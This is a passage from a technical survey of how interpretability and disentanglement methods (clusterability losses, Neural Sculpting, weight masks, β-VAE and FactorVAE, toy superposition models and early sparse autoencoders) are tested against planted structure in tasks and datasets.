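Clustering scores, like recovery scores, need a chance baseline. Filan and colleagues supplied one in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) by training networks on random data, which have no structure to find. Pruning (removing the smallest weights) made these networks more clusterable, but no more so than random networks with the same distribution of weights, so sparsity alone accounted for the increase. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan and colleagues added a penalty based on a clustering score to the training loss, which made simple feedforward networks more clusterable with little drop in accuracy.

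Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, use a simpler score. They assign the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix to clusters and compute

C = (sum of w² for connections within a cluster) / (sum of w² for all connections)

The training loss is L_task − λC, so a higher C lowers it. With k clusters of equal size, evenly spread weights give C = 1/k. In an ordinary image classifier, the best two clusters the algorithm found had a C of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance.

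Golechha and colleagues divided each layer into consecutive blocks of equal size before training, because starting from clusters that the algorithm had found brought no lasting benefit. A small transformer trained this way solved modular addition completely, and C reached 1 in every component.

The score of 1 shows that the optimiser achieved what the loss rewards, but not that the blocks correspond to parts of the task, because Golechha and colleagues chose the blocks arbitrarily and planted no parts in the task. If the same blocks were trained on a task like the retina task, one could check whether the left pixels all ended up in one block.

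### Pruning towards a planted hierarchy

In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) planted a hierarchy of parts in their tasks, which are Boolean functions that turn one string of bits into another. They built each function from a graph of AND and OR gates, in which some groups of gates have their own inputs and some feed several later gates.

Patil and colleagues first checked whether ordinary training would produce modular structure. In one task, outputs 1 and 2 depend only on inputs 1 and 2, and outputs 3 and 4 depend only on inputs 3 and 4. Networks of nine shapes all learned it perfectly. To measure how strongly each input was connected to each output, they multiplied the sizes of the weights along each path between them and added up the results. Unrelated inputs and outputs had significantly weaker connections than related ones in networks with one hidden layer, but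 the difference was not significant in networks with two or three.

Their remedy leaves the loss alone. It is the usual cross-entropy for predicting bits, with a small penalty on squared weights. The pressure towards modules comes from pruning in two stages:

1. Remove the hidden units that matter least to the loss, retrain, and repeat for as long as accuracy holds.
2. Do the same with individual connections, starting with the smallest weights.

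One planted graph routes everything through three gates and then through two. Pruning connections alone usually found the two-gate bottleneck but missed the three-gate one. Patil and colleagues suspect that early pruning removes some connections from every unit, leaving none able to act as a gate that needs all the inputs. Pruning whole units before connections solved the problem.

To find modules in the pruned network, they grouped units that fed the same later units, then joined groups in neighbouring layers if most of their connections ran between them. They tested 36 networks on each of four graphs, including one with no separable parts as a control. The success rate was high when the network had more layers than the graph. In further tests, it fell as the planted parts shared more of their inputs and when fewer later gates used a part's output.

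Network depth also affected the results. On a graph with five levels, shallower networks recovered the parts with separate inputs but merged the middle and final parts into one. This is not necessarily a failure, because the same Boolean function can be drawn as several graphs with different numbers of levels, and a shallow network has too few layers to represent the deepest one. The planted graph is one of several correct descriptions of the task, so a score against it partly measures whether the network's depth suits the graph the experimenter chose.

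### Testing function with weight masks

Apart from the removal tests and Clune and colleagues' search for nodes that solve a subproblem, the work described so far starts from a network's wiring. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, start from its functions instead. They object that a cluster of connected units may not correspond to any function, and that two functions can share units without sharing weights.

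Their method freezes a trained network and gives each weight an adjustable probability of being kept. A second round of training tunes these probabilities on one subtask only, with a penalty for keeping weights. This produces a mask that keeps the weights needed for that subtask and deletes the rest. If the masked network can do the chosen subtask but not the other one, the kept weights are specific to the chosen subtask. Inverting the mask deletes exactly those weights, which shows whether the rest of the network still works without them.

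Inverting the mask matters because finding a mask proves little by itself. Golechha and colleagues cite Wortsman and others (2020), who found subnetworks that perform well on given tasks inside a network with random, untrained weights. A search through many weights may therefore turn up a subnetwork that the full network never relied on. This is much less likely if deleting the subnetwork destroys the network's ability to do the task.

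In one planted task, the network adds or multiplies two numbers modulo 100, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped most in the first and last layers and less in the layers between, so there was some specialisation. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

Another task asks for two separate sums, a + b and c + d, each with its own inputs and outputs. One adder could serve for both. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, so sharing was possible. Its accuracy under the masks was:

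| Weights kept | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Those needed for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for a + b | 20% | 94% |

Guessing would score 1 percent. The network had learned addition twice, in two almost independent sets of weights. A recurrent network also learned it twice, and its two sets of weights were even more separate. Csordás and colleagues conclude that whether a network shares weights between operations depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are alike.

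Csordás and colleagues count this network as a failure because they wanted identical jobs to use the same module, although it would look like a success by a wiring score, with two modules for two sums. "Modular" covers both separation and reuse, but the connection and clustering penalties encourage only separation. Neural Sculpting looks for reuse, but only of a result that several later gates need. Patil and colleagues accept that a network with fixed connections has to relearn an operation for each new set of inputs.

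### Modules with planted directions

*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites Csordás and colleagues and Mittal and others (2022) as evidence that networks with separate modules built into their architecture often fail to make the best use of them. The paper proposes a learning rule to align a network's modules with those of the task.

Their planted task makes the comparison almost as direct as in sparse coding. The target is a sum of k modules, each a mixture of sine waves that depends on the input x only through its projection onto one direction uᵢ:

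y(x) = (1/√k) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ sin(ωᵢⱼ uᵢ·x + φᵢⱼ)

The experimenter draws the directions uᵢ, amplitudes a, frequencies ω and phases φ at random. The learner is a sum of small networks, each of which receives only a learned projection of x. Recovery means that the learned projections match the planted ones.

As with dictionaries, the order, signs and lengths of the directions don't matter. If each module receives several projections at once, it can undo any invertible mixing of them, so a method can recover at most the subspace they span.

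Boopathy and colleagues report that their rule can learn the true modules and improves generalisation, including on inputs unlike the training data. They also give a theoretical argument for modularity. In their simplified model, the number of samples an ordinary network needs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, while the number a suitably modular network needs on a modular task doesn't depend on the dimension. The result assumes that the task is a sum of modules with low-dimensional inputs.

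### From planted tasks to real ones

Some experiments use real images but plant a known division in the task. Patil and colleagues placed two handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image set, side by side and trained networks to classify both. Their method found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials. In a harder version, the network computed three Boolean functions of the two digits. The method usually found the three output modules, but it found the two input modules only in deeper networks and rarely divided the middle layers correctly. Boopathy and colleagues report better generalisation first on sine waves and then on Compositional CIFAR-10, a task based on a standard set of small photographs.

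In these tasks the experimenter knows how the images combine but not how a network should recognise each image. Patil and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9 for joining groups of units on Boolean functions and 0.6 on digits. On a task of unknown structure, a researcher would have no known modules to check the choice of threshold against.

Liu and colleagues tried their length penalty on ordinary MNIST, where accuracy fell from 98.5 to 98.0 percent. They cautioned that it may not work on larger problems. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) combined the method with an automated search for circuits, and *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extended the penalty to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. Other researchers leave training unchanged and decompose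 a trained network's weights into mechanisms.

Golechha and colleagues used the most realistic models. They trained CIFAR-10 image classifiers with a clusterability loss and four clusters, then switched clusters off to see which classes the network got worse at recognising. One cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, and another for deer. In a network trained without the loss, the circuits for each class had 61 percent more parameters on average.

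The smaller circuits are a real gain, because they were compared with those of an ordinary network. The specialised clusters are harder to interpret, because Csordás and colleagues had already found weights that served a single class in image classifiers trained without any modularity objective. Also, no one knows how ten classes should divide among four clusters. Golechha and colleagues observe that the ship cluster also helps with aeroplanes and birds, and suggest that this is because all three have a pointed front. They may be right, but they could probably have found an explanation for a different grouping too.

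They also fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model, on Wikipedia text. They report that most predictions in the modular version need only one or two of the four clusters, while many in the ordinary version need three or four. Their appendix, however, describes the count as the number of clusters that cannot make the prediction when the others are turned off. By that definition, a count of one means that each of the other three clusters could make the prediction alone, which would be a sign of redundancy more than of specialisation.

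## Disentanglement on rendered images with known factors, 2016 to 2025

Disentanglement researchers plant factors of variation in rendered images and look for them in a network's activations, where each latent should respond to only one factor. Researchers who plant modules in a task look for them in the network's wiring instead.

The best-known dataset of this kind is dSprites, which Matthey and colleagues released in 2017. Each image shows a single shape in 64 × 64 black and white pixels. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, list five factors: shape (3 values), size (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32) and vertical position (32). The dataset has one image for each combination, 737,280 in total, so the factors are statistically independent. Shapes3D, a later dataset, has 480,000 colour images of an object in a simple scene. Its six factors are the object's shape,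 size and colour, the colours of the floor and wall, and the orientation.

### The β-VAE and FactorVAE

Most disentanglement methods build on the variational autoencoder, or VAE. Like a sparse autoencoder, it encodes an input and then rebuilds it, but it has only a few latents (often ten) and adds noise to them. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for every latent. During training, the model draws each latent's value zⱼ from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and the decoder rebuilds the image from these values.

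Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE in 2016. Its loss for one image is

L = reconstruction error + β · ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

The sum comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it measures how far the latents are from independent standard normal variables, which have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds nothing to the sum, but it carries no information about the image. One with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 adds about 2.3. The penalty therefore discourages latents from carrying information, and β sets how strongly. With β = 1 the model is an ordinary VAE.

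Kim and Mnih point out that the penalty, averaged over the dataset, has two parts:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

I(x; z) is the mutual information between images and latents, which measures how much the latents reveal about the image. In the other part, q(z) is the distribution of the latents over the whole dataset and p(z) is the independent standard normal. Reducing this part pushes the latents towards independence, which is useful if the planted factors are independent. Raising β reduces both parts, and the reconstructions get worse because reducing the mutual information removes detail that the decoder needs.

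Kim and Mnih designed FactorVAE to avoid this trade-off. It keeps β at 1 and adds a penalty on dependence alone:

γ · KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) q(z₂) … q(z_d))

This quantity, the total correlation, is zero exactly when the d latents are independent of one another. Calculating it directly takes too much computation, so Kim and Mnih train a second network to distinguish real lists of latent values from scrambled ones, in which each value comes from a different image. They then estimate the total correlation from this network's outputs. They warn that a low total correlation is not enough for disentanglement, because latents that carry no information are also independent.

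### Scoring recovery by holding a factor fixed

Higgins and colleagues based their score on what happens when one factor stays the same:

1. Pick a factor and draw many pairs of images that share its value but vary randomly in everything else.
2. Encode both images of each pair, take the absolute difference in each latent, and average these differences over the pairs.
3. Train a linear classifier to name the fixed factor from the averages. Its accuracy is the score.

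If a latent follows only horizontal position, its difference is zero whenever horizontal position is fixed, and the classifier can learn this. But Kim and Mnih found a β-VAE that scored 100 percent on dSprites, leaving shape out of the test, although it had ignored orientation completely. It used three latents:

| Factor held fixed | Horizontal latent | Vertical latent | Size latent |
|---|---|---|---|
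| Horizontal position | 0 | above 0 | above 0 |
| Vertical position | above 0 | 0 | above 0 |
| Size | above 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| Orientation | above 0 | above 0 | above 0 |

The classifier identifies orientation by elimination, since orientation is the only case in which every latent changes. In general, a model that has found K − 1 of K factors can get a perfect score.

Kim and Mnih's replacement also fixes one factor, but it records only which latent varies least, after scaling each latent by its usual spread. A majority vote then assigns each latent to one factor. The three latents in the table can be assigned to at most three of the four factors, so the score can't exceed 75 percent. On dSprites, the two scores' rankings of models had a correlation of only 0.44.

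On dSprites, FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 on the new score, against 0.73 for the β-VAE at a similar reconstruction error. Both could capture position and size, but neither reliably captured shape. Kim and Mnih suggest that this is partly because shape is discrete and the latents are continuous.

The new score has a different flaw. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, built three latents from three independent standard normal factors f₁, f₂ and f₃:

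- 0.5f₁ + 0.4f₂ + 0.5f₃
- 0.4f₁ + 0.5f₂ + 0.5f₃
- 0.4f₁ + 0.4f₂ + 0.6f₃

The score is a perfect 1 even though every latent mixes every factor. Fixing f₁ removes 38 percent of the variance of the latent at the top of the list and about 24 percent of that of the others. That latent always varies least, so the vote is always right. The score depends only on which latent responds most to a factor, not on how strongly the others respond.

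A third score, the mutual information gap (MIG), does take the others into account:

MIG = average over factors of (I₁ − I₂) / H

I₁ is the mutual information between the factor and its most informative latent, I₂ is the mutual information between the factor and its second most informative latent, and H is the factor's entropy, the total information needed to specify it. A factor contributes 1 if one latent captures it completely and no other latent reflects it, and 0 if the top two latents are equally informative. Sepliarskaia and colleagues analysed five scores and found that only MIG was high for representations with the property it was meant to measure and low for those without it.

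The choice of score can change which of two models ranks as more disentangled. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) shows two models that look about equally disentangled when one varies each latent in turn and inspects the images. The first scores 0.66 on MIG and the second scores 0.33. The order reverses on DCI Disentanglement, which measures how far each latent is useful for predicting only one factor. There the first scores 0.77 and the second scores 0.94.

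### Why the images do not determine the factors

Suppose the planted factors are an object's size c₁ and brightness c₂. Each is measured in standard deviations from its average, and the two are independent standard normal variables. Now define two new variables:

u₁ = (c₁ + c₂)/√2

u₂ = (c₂ − c₁)/√2

This rotates the coordinates by 45 degrees. The new variables u₁ and u₂ each have variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is half the variance of c₂ minus half the variance of c₁, which is zero. Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are independent, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard normal variables.

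A second drawing program could take u₁ and u₂ as its settings, compute c₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and c₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2, and then draw the same picture as the original program. Each image would be equally likely under either program. In the original, one setting controls size and the other brightness, but in the new program, raising u₁ makes the object larger and brighter, and raising u₂ makes it smaller and brighter. A method that learns only from the images cannot determine which program drew them, and if its latents match the settings of one program, each latent will mix the two settings of the other.

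A normal distribution looks the same from every angle, so this might seem like a special case. With planted dictionaries it would be, because uniform coefficients leave a cube whose edges give the atoms away. But that clue depends on the atoms adding up linearly. An image decoder can be almost any function, and Locatello and colleagues use this freedom to extend the argument to any independent, continuous factors:

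1. Convert each factor to its percentile, which makes it uniform.
2. Convert the percentile to the matching value of a standard normal variable.
3. Rotate the results so that every new variable depends on every old one.
4. Undo the conversions of steps 2 and 1.

For two factors uniform between 0 and 1, this takes (0.84, 0.50) to (0.76, 0.24) with the 45-degree rotation above. The new variables have exactly the same distribution as the original factors, but changing any one of the original factors changes all of the new variables. Infinitely many rotations have this effect, so infinitely many wrong answers fit the images as well as the right one, and collecting more images doesn't rule them out.

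The dSprites factors take discrete values, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them, but a similar trick works. If the horizontal and vertical positions are each numbered from 0 to 31, one can replace the horizontal position with the remainder when the sum of the two is divided by 32. The new variable is still uniform and independent of the vertical position, and the two together still determine where the shape is.

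The theorem applies only to methods that learn from separate images without labels or other information, and it does not show that disentanglement fails in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) notes that the theorem takes no account of structure that real images may have. A method can succeed if it has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, and the preferred solution happens to be the true one. Success therefore depends on both the method and the dataset. A good score on dSprites shows that the method suits that dataset, but not whether it would suit different images.

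### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues then tested the methods in practice. They trained six VAE-based methods, including β-VAE and FactorVAE, on seven datasets, using six regularisation strengths for each method and 50 random seeds (which set the initial weights and other random choices). This produced more than 12,000 models, all with the same network architecture.

Increasing the regularisation generally made the noisy latents less correlated, as the penalties were designed to do. But researchers normally use the latents' means, without the noise, as the representation, and for most methods the means became more correlated.

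The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores, averaged over datasets and scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59 percent, and the rest was due to the random seed. A lucky run with a bad setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. The gap between FactorVAE and β-VAE in Kim and Mnih's experiment may be real for their settings, but across this larger set no method was consistently best. (The six strengths were fixed in advance, and Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that particular methods might have done better with others.)

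Variation between seeds would matter less if researchers could pick out the good runs. Locatello and colleagues tried to do this without labels, using the reconstruction error, the KL penalty, the full training objective and the estimated total correlation, but none of these tracked disentanglement consistently.

They also tried choosing a setting where labels were available and transferring it. They picked the method and strength that scored highest for one seed, trained with another seed, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a randomly chosen model. Pure chance would give about 50 percent. Locatello and colleagues later repeated the test with more than 14,000 models and an eighth dataset:

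| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Only the figures for a different dataset are relevant to someone with unlabelled images, and they are close to chance. Even with a well-chosen setting, that person would still have to tell good seeds from bad ones. Locatello and colleagues mention one possible solution, a heuristic by Duan and colleagues (2019) that selects models by their stability.

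If researchers used the known factors to choose the best of many runs, a high score on a planted test shows that the method can produce a disentangled model. Researchers can't choose runs this way on real images, where the factors aren't known, and the typical run may be much worse. Kim and Mnih had already seen a hint of this on Shapes3D, where the best β-VAE and the best FactorVAE both scored a perfect 1.00, but many other runs failed to separate shape from size.

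### The same factors with slightly different pixels

The theorem does not explain why some β-VAEs find the planted factors far more often than an arbitrary rotation would. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, attribute this to the encoder's noise. The standard normal distribution is the same in every direction, but the encoder adds noise to each latent separately, so the loss is lower for some rotations than for others.

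Suppose one factor affects the pixels more strongly than another. A latent that follows only the strong factor needs to be precise, while one that follows only the weak factor can be noisy, which lowers the penalty. If both latents mix the two factors equally, neither can be very noisy. In the simplest case, with a linear decoder and factors whose effects on the pixels are perpendicular, mixing raises the loss by about

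β log((a² + b²) / 2ab)

where a and b are the strengths of the two effects. If one effect is twice as strong as the other, this comes to 0.22β. If they are equally strong, it is zero and the loss doesn't favour either solution.

A β-VAE tends to align its latents with the directions in which the images vary most and least, as principal component analysis does. Zietlow and colleagues prove this for a simplified linear VAE. They argue that the alignment in a nonlinear VAE depends on local variation, meaning how the pixels respond to small changes around each image. On this account, β-VAEs do well on the standard datasets because the planted factors happen to coincide with the directions of local variation.

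To test the idea, Zietlow and colleagues changed the images while leaving the factors alone:

1. They trained several β-VAEs and kept the most and the least disentangled, as measured by MIG.
2. They trained another network to turn an image's factors into a faint pattern to add to the image. Its loss rewarded patterns that made the images easier to rebuild from the entangled model's latents and harder to rebuild from the disentangled model's.
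3. They added the patterns to every image and trained new models from scratch.

No pixel changed by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each pattern depends only on the image's factors, so the altered dataset has the same factors as before, and they are still independent. As a control, Zietlow and colleagues added random noise of the same size. The average MIG over ten seeds on Shapes3D was:

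| Method | Original images | Altered images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

β-TCVAE penalises total correlation, like FactorVAE, but estimates it differently. An ordinary autoencoder, which has no reason to prefer any rotation, scored 0.06, so the alteration reduced β-VAE and FactorVAE almost to that level. Random noise did no harm, which means that the structure of the pattern caused the drop.

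The results on dSprites are less clear, so the evidence against the VAEs comes mainly from Shapes3D. The β-VAE's MIG fell from 0.23 to 0.07 on the altered dSprites images, but random noise alone lowered it to 0.14. FactorVAE scored lower on the noisy images (0.16) than on the altered ones (0.20). Zietlow and colleagues explain that dSprites images vary so little that noise can hide the weaker factors, such as orientation.

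SlowVAE and PCL (permutation contrastive learning) both learn from images in a time sequence, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to them. SlowVAE has a proof of identifiability, but its score on Shapes3D fell by three quarters when the images were altered. Zietlow and colleagues conclude that it relied more on local variation than on the time structure its proof uses. PCL is not a VAE, and its scores barely changed, which shows that the altered images still contain enough information to find the factors, at least when they are presented in sequence.

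Zietlow and colleagues used the known factors to design the alteration specifically to mislead VAEs, so the poor results on the altered images may not carry over to natural photographs. They leave open whether real images have the helpful local structure. The alteration still casts doubt on the original benchmark result. If β-VAEs found the factors because the factors were independent causes of the images, a faint pattern that keeps them independent should not have mattered so much.

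### Factors that occur together

The standard datasets also make every combination of factors equally common, which is rare in real data. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of body height and foot length. Tall people with small feet are easy to imagine, but a dataset of real people will contain few of them.

Under the impossibility theorem, the true factors and their rotations fit the data equally well, but when the factors are correlated, the true ones fit worse. Suppose c₁ and c₂ are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8. The sum c₁ + c₂ has variance 3.6, the difference c₁ − c₂ has variance 0.4, and the two are independent. After rescaling, the sum and difference match the VAE's independent standard normal distribution, while c₁ and c₂ do not. For example, a model with one latent for height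 and one for foot length would generate too many tall people with small feet. A model with one latent for overall size and another for the difference between height and foot length would reproduce the correlation.

Träuble and colleagues prove more generally that, under some smoothness conditions, a model that assumes independent latents can reach the best possible fit to data with dependent factors only if it is entangled. The entangled model resembles the merged atom in dictionary learning, which lowered the total size of the coefficients when two atoms often appeared together. SAEs have a related problem with correlated features.

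For their experiments, they made five correlated datasets:

| Source | Correlated factors |
|---|---|
| Shapes3D | object size and viewing angle |
| dSprites | orientation and horizontal position |
| MPI3D (images of a robot arm) | the arm's two degrees of freedom |
| Shapes3D | object colour and object size |
| Shapes3D | object colour and viewing angle |

They sampled the two chosen factors with probability proportional to exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)²/2σ²), where α puts both factors on the same scale, and sampled the other factors uniformly. They set σ to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.7 of a factor's range, with smaller values giving stronger correlation, and included a control without correlation. With σ = 0.2, an image with one factor at its minimum and the other at its maximum is about 270,000 times rarer than one where the two match.

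Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models, using the six unsupervised methods that Locatello and colleagues had used, plus a weakly supervised one. They report that the unsupervised methods failed to separate the correlated factors. For example, they trained 180 models on Shapes3D with size and viewing angle strongly correlated. In the model with the best DCI score, one latent followed the main line of correlation, changing both factors together, and another followed the smaller deviations from that line. These two latents correspond to the sum and difference in the example with c₁ and c₂.

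Whether this counts as failure depends on what the model is for. Overall size is a good variable for describing the training data. Träuble and colleagues want separate factors because a model may later be used on data with different correlations, and because users may want to change one factor alone or may need to exclude a sensitive factor, such as sex, from decisions about people. For interpretability, the worry is that a latent labelled "height" might also respond to foot length.

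### Simulated and real robot images

Rendered images lack the imperfections of photographs. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2019) introduced MPI3D, a dataset of camera images with known factors. According to *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020), it contains over a million images of physical objects with seven independent factors, including the object's colour, shape, size and position. Gondal and colleagues also supplied two simulated versions.

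They found that representations transferred poorly when a model trained on simulated images was applied directly to real ones. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* gives figures for a similar comparison, using Kim and Mnih's score. DEAR is the method that the paper proposes, here in a simplified form, and TCVAE is an unsupervised baseline:

| Images | DEAR | TCVAE |
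|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Real only | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Transfer between simulated and real | 0.49 to 0.56 | 0.34 to 0.36 |

Each method scored almost the same when trained on real images as when trained on simulated ones, so the use of camera images was not itself an obstacle. However, encoders trained on simulated images failed to transfer to real ones. A planted test on simulated images could therefore give a good estimate of how well a method will do when retrained on similar real images, but little information about how well a particular trained model will do on them.

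This comparison changes only how realistic the images look. The objects in MPI3D were still deliberately placed, with factors that varied independently, and the results don't conflict with those on correlated factors.

### Whether extra information restores recovery

Defenders of disentanglement can reply that the negative results concern the hardest version of the problem, in which a method receives separate images and nothing else. Locatello and colleagues themselves recommend moving away from this version. A little extra information can be enough to distinguish the true factors from a rotation of them. For example, two images might show objects with the same size but different brightness, with c = (1, 0) and c = (1, 2). Only one of the true factors differs, but the rotated variables go from (0.71, −0.71) to (2.12, 0.71), so both differ. A method given the information that only some of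 the factors changed can use it to favour the true ones, even without knowing which changed. Neighbouring video frames could supply such pairs.

Träuble and colleagues tested this idea with a method that trains on pairs of images differing in an unknown number of factors. It compares the encoder's outputs for the two images, estimates which latents should be the same, and averages those latents across the pair. They report that this training can separate correlated factors, and that a small number of labels can also correct a model after unsupervised training. This is good evidence for the defence, because the unsupervised methods failed on the correlated datasets.

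Extra information, such as labels, helps only if it corrects the part of the objective that is wrong. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that when factors are correlated, an objective that minimises the mutual information between parts of the representation can fail even with labels for every factor. Correlated factors share information, so parts that follow them accurately must share it too. The paper proposes conditional independence instead, which allows the parts to share the information that the correlation accounts for.

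Causal representation learning looks for factors that may influence one another. Its methods typically use extra information, such as the effects of interventions or several views of the same scene, and many come with identifiability proofs. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025), Gamella, Bing and Runge tested methods from several approaches on a controlled optical experiment. They built the experiment to satisfy the field's core assumptions and used its inputs as the known factors, but none of the methods recovered them.

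Gamella and colleagues then replaced the apparatus with a simpler synthetic version. Most of the methods failed on that too, so the messiness of real measurements can't be the only cause. They also found that some methods relied on assumptions about how the factors combine to form an image, which the real data violated.

Extra information can make it possible to recover the factors, but a method that uses it still needs to be tested, even when recovery has been proved possible. The β-VAE results on Shapes3D also show why one planted dataset isn't enough. Much of the method's success came from how the independent causes happened to affect the pixels, although the results looked like evidence that it finds independent causes. Researchers can check for this by building two datasets with the same factors, one that satisfies the method's stated assumption and one that doesn't. If the method does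 equally well on both, something other than that assumption explains its success.

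## Toy superposition models and the first sparse autoencoders, 2022 to 2023

Language model researchers went back to sparse coding in 2022. Superposition would explain why so many neurons in these models respond to several unrelated things, and the ten or so latents of a typical VAE would be far too few to separate the features.

### A network that chooses how to store its features

Elhage and colleagues wanted to watch superposition form in a network whose input features they knew. Each input is a list x of n features. Feature i is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

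h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The loss, averaged over inputs, is

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs. If the column of W for a feature shrinks to zero, the network has dropped that feature.

One experiment had 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network always stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other 15. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always on. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them by letting their directions overlap, and the less important features overlapped first.

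The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, shows why. Let p be the probability that a feature is on, and let the importances be 1 and I. The network has two main options if I is at most 1:

- It can drop the second feature, with W = (1, 0), and always guess that feature's average. The loss is I(p/3 − p²/4).
- It can store both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. If only the first feature is on, h is positive. The first output is then correct, and the ReLU turns the negative second output into a correct zero. Errors occur only when both features are on, and each output is then off by the smaller of the two values. The loss is p²(1 + I)/6.

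If the two features are equally important, storing both is better whenever p is below 4/7. If the second is only a tenth as important as the first, p has to be below 0.16. If the second is much more important, it can take up the whole dimension. The best solution changes abruptly where the loss curves cross. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and they found it both in their calculations and in trained networks.

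"Toy Models of Superposition" also tests features that always fire together. The network stores such features at right angles if it has room, and side by side if it doesn't. With still less room, it keeps only their sum. A feature planted in the input may therefore never reach the activations. If the network has dropped a feature or merged it with another, no method could recover it from the activations, and it would be unfair to count that as the method's failure.

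### Training for single-feature neurons

Researchers can deal with superposition by training a network without it or by looking for the overlapping directions after training. Elhage and colleagues report that the first approach is easy in their toy models. Adding a penalty λ‖h‖₁ to the loss removes superposition, but the network then does worse at its task because it no longer represents the less important features.

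In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) looked for a way to avoid that drawback. They used 512 features, each active in one input out of 64, so about eight were active at once. A fixed random matrix projected these features into 64 dimensions. The network received the resulting 64 numbers, passed them through one layer of ReLU neurons (usually 1,024) and had to output the original 512 values.

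To find out which neurons were monosemantic, meaning that they respond to a single feature, they switched on one feature at a time at full strength and computed

r = (neuron's largest response to any feature) / (sum of its responses to all features)

They counted a neuron as monosemantic if r was above 0.999. They admit the threshold is arbitrary, but many neurons had an r of almost exactly 1. The measure can miss a neuron that also fires for certain combinations of features, because r is computed with only one feature on at a time.

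Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, so the training loss could not be used to tell how interpretable a network was. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron and another five had two.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which protect against interference by keeping a neuron inactive until its signal is strong. In one network, these neurons activated only once their feature reached a strength of about 0.4. When both features and interference were rarer, the cutoff fell to about 0.3.

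Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every bias near −1. No neuron fires there, so the network can't learn. They added a weight decay on the biases alone, which shrinks them towards zero until neurons begin to fire, and turned it off for the second half of training. The finished network therefore minimises the original loss, and the changes to training only affect which minimum it reaches. An L1 penalty on the neurons' activations, which does change the objective, produced about as many monosemantic neurons at its best setting.

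The effect on the loss depended on the number of neurons:

| Neurons | Loss compared with biases that start near zero |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | no visible difference |
| 256 to 512 | slightly higher |
| more than 512 | lower |

Jermyn and colleagues say at one point that monosemanticity does not raise the loss even with fewer neurons than features, but their results at 256 and 384 neurons show that it raises it slightly. They tentatively explain the pattern by suggesting that neurons respond to several features when there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own. Adding neurons takes more computation, and when they tried to reduce this by removing connections, the loss rose considerably.

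In the main task, the network was trained to output the planted features themselves, a target that nobody could give a language model. In a second task, the network had to output a different random mixture of the features, and it still developed roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature. This is better evidence that the method could work when the true features are not available as training targets. In a third task, which involved computing absolute values, negative starting biases were not enough, and the network also needed slower weight decay or a higher learning rate.

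### Recovering planted directions with an autoencoder

In an interim report of December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, tested whether a simple sparse autoencoder could find planted features in superposition. They weren't sure it would, since it might rebuild the data well using directions that didn't match the planted features.

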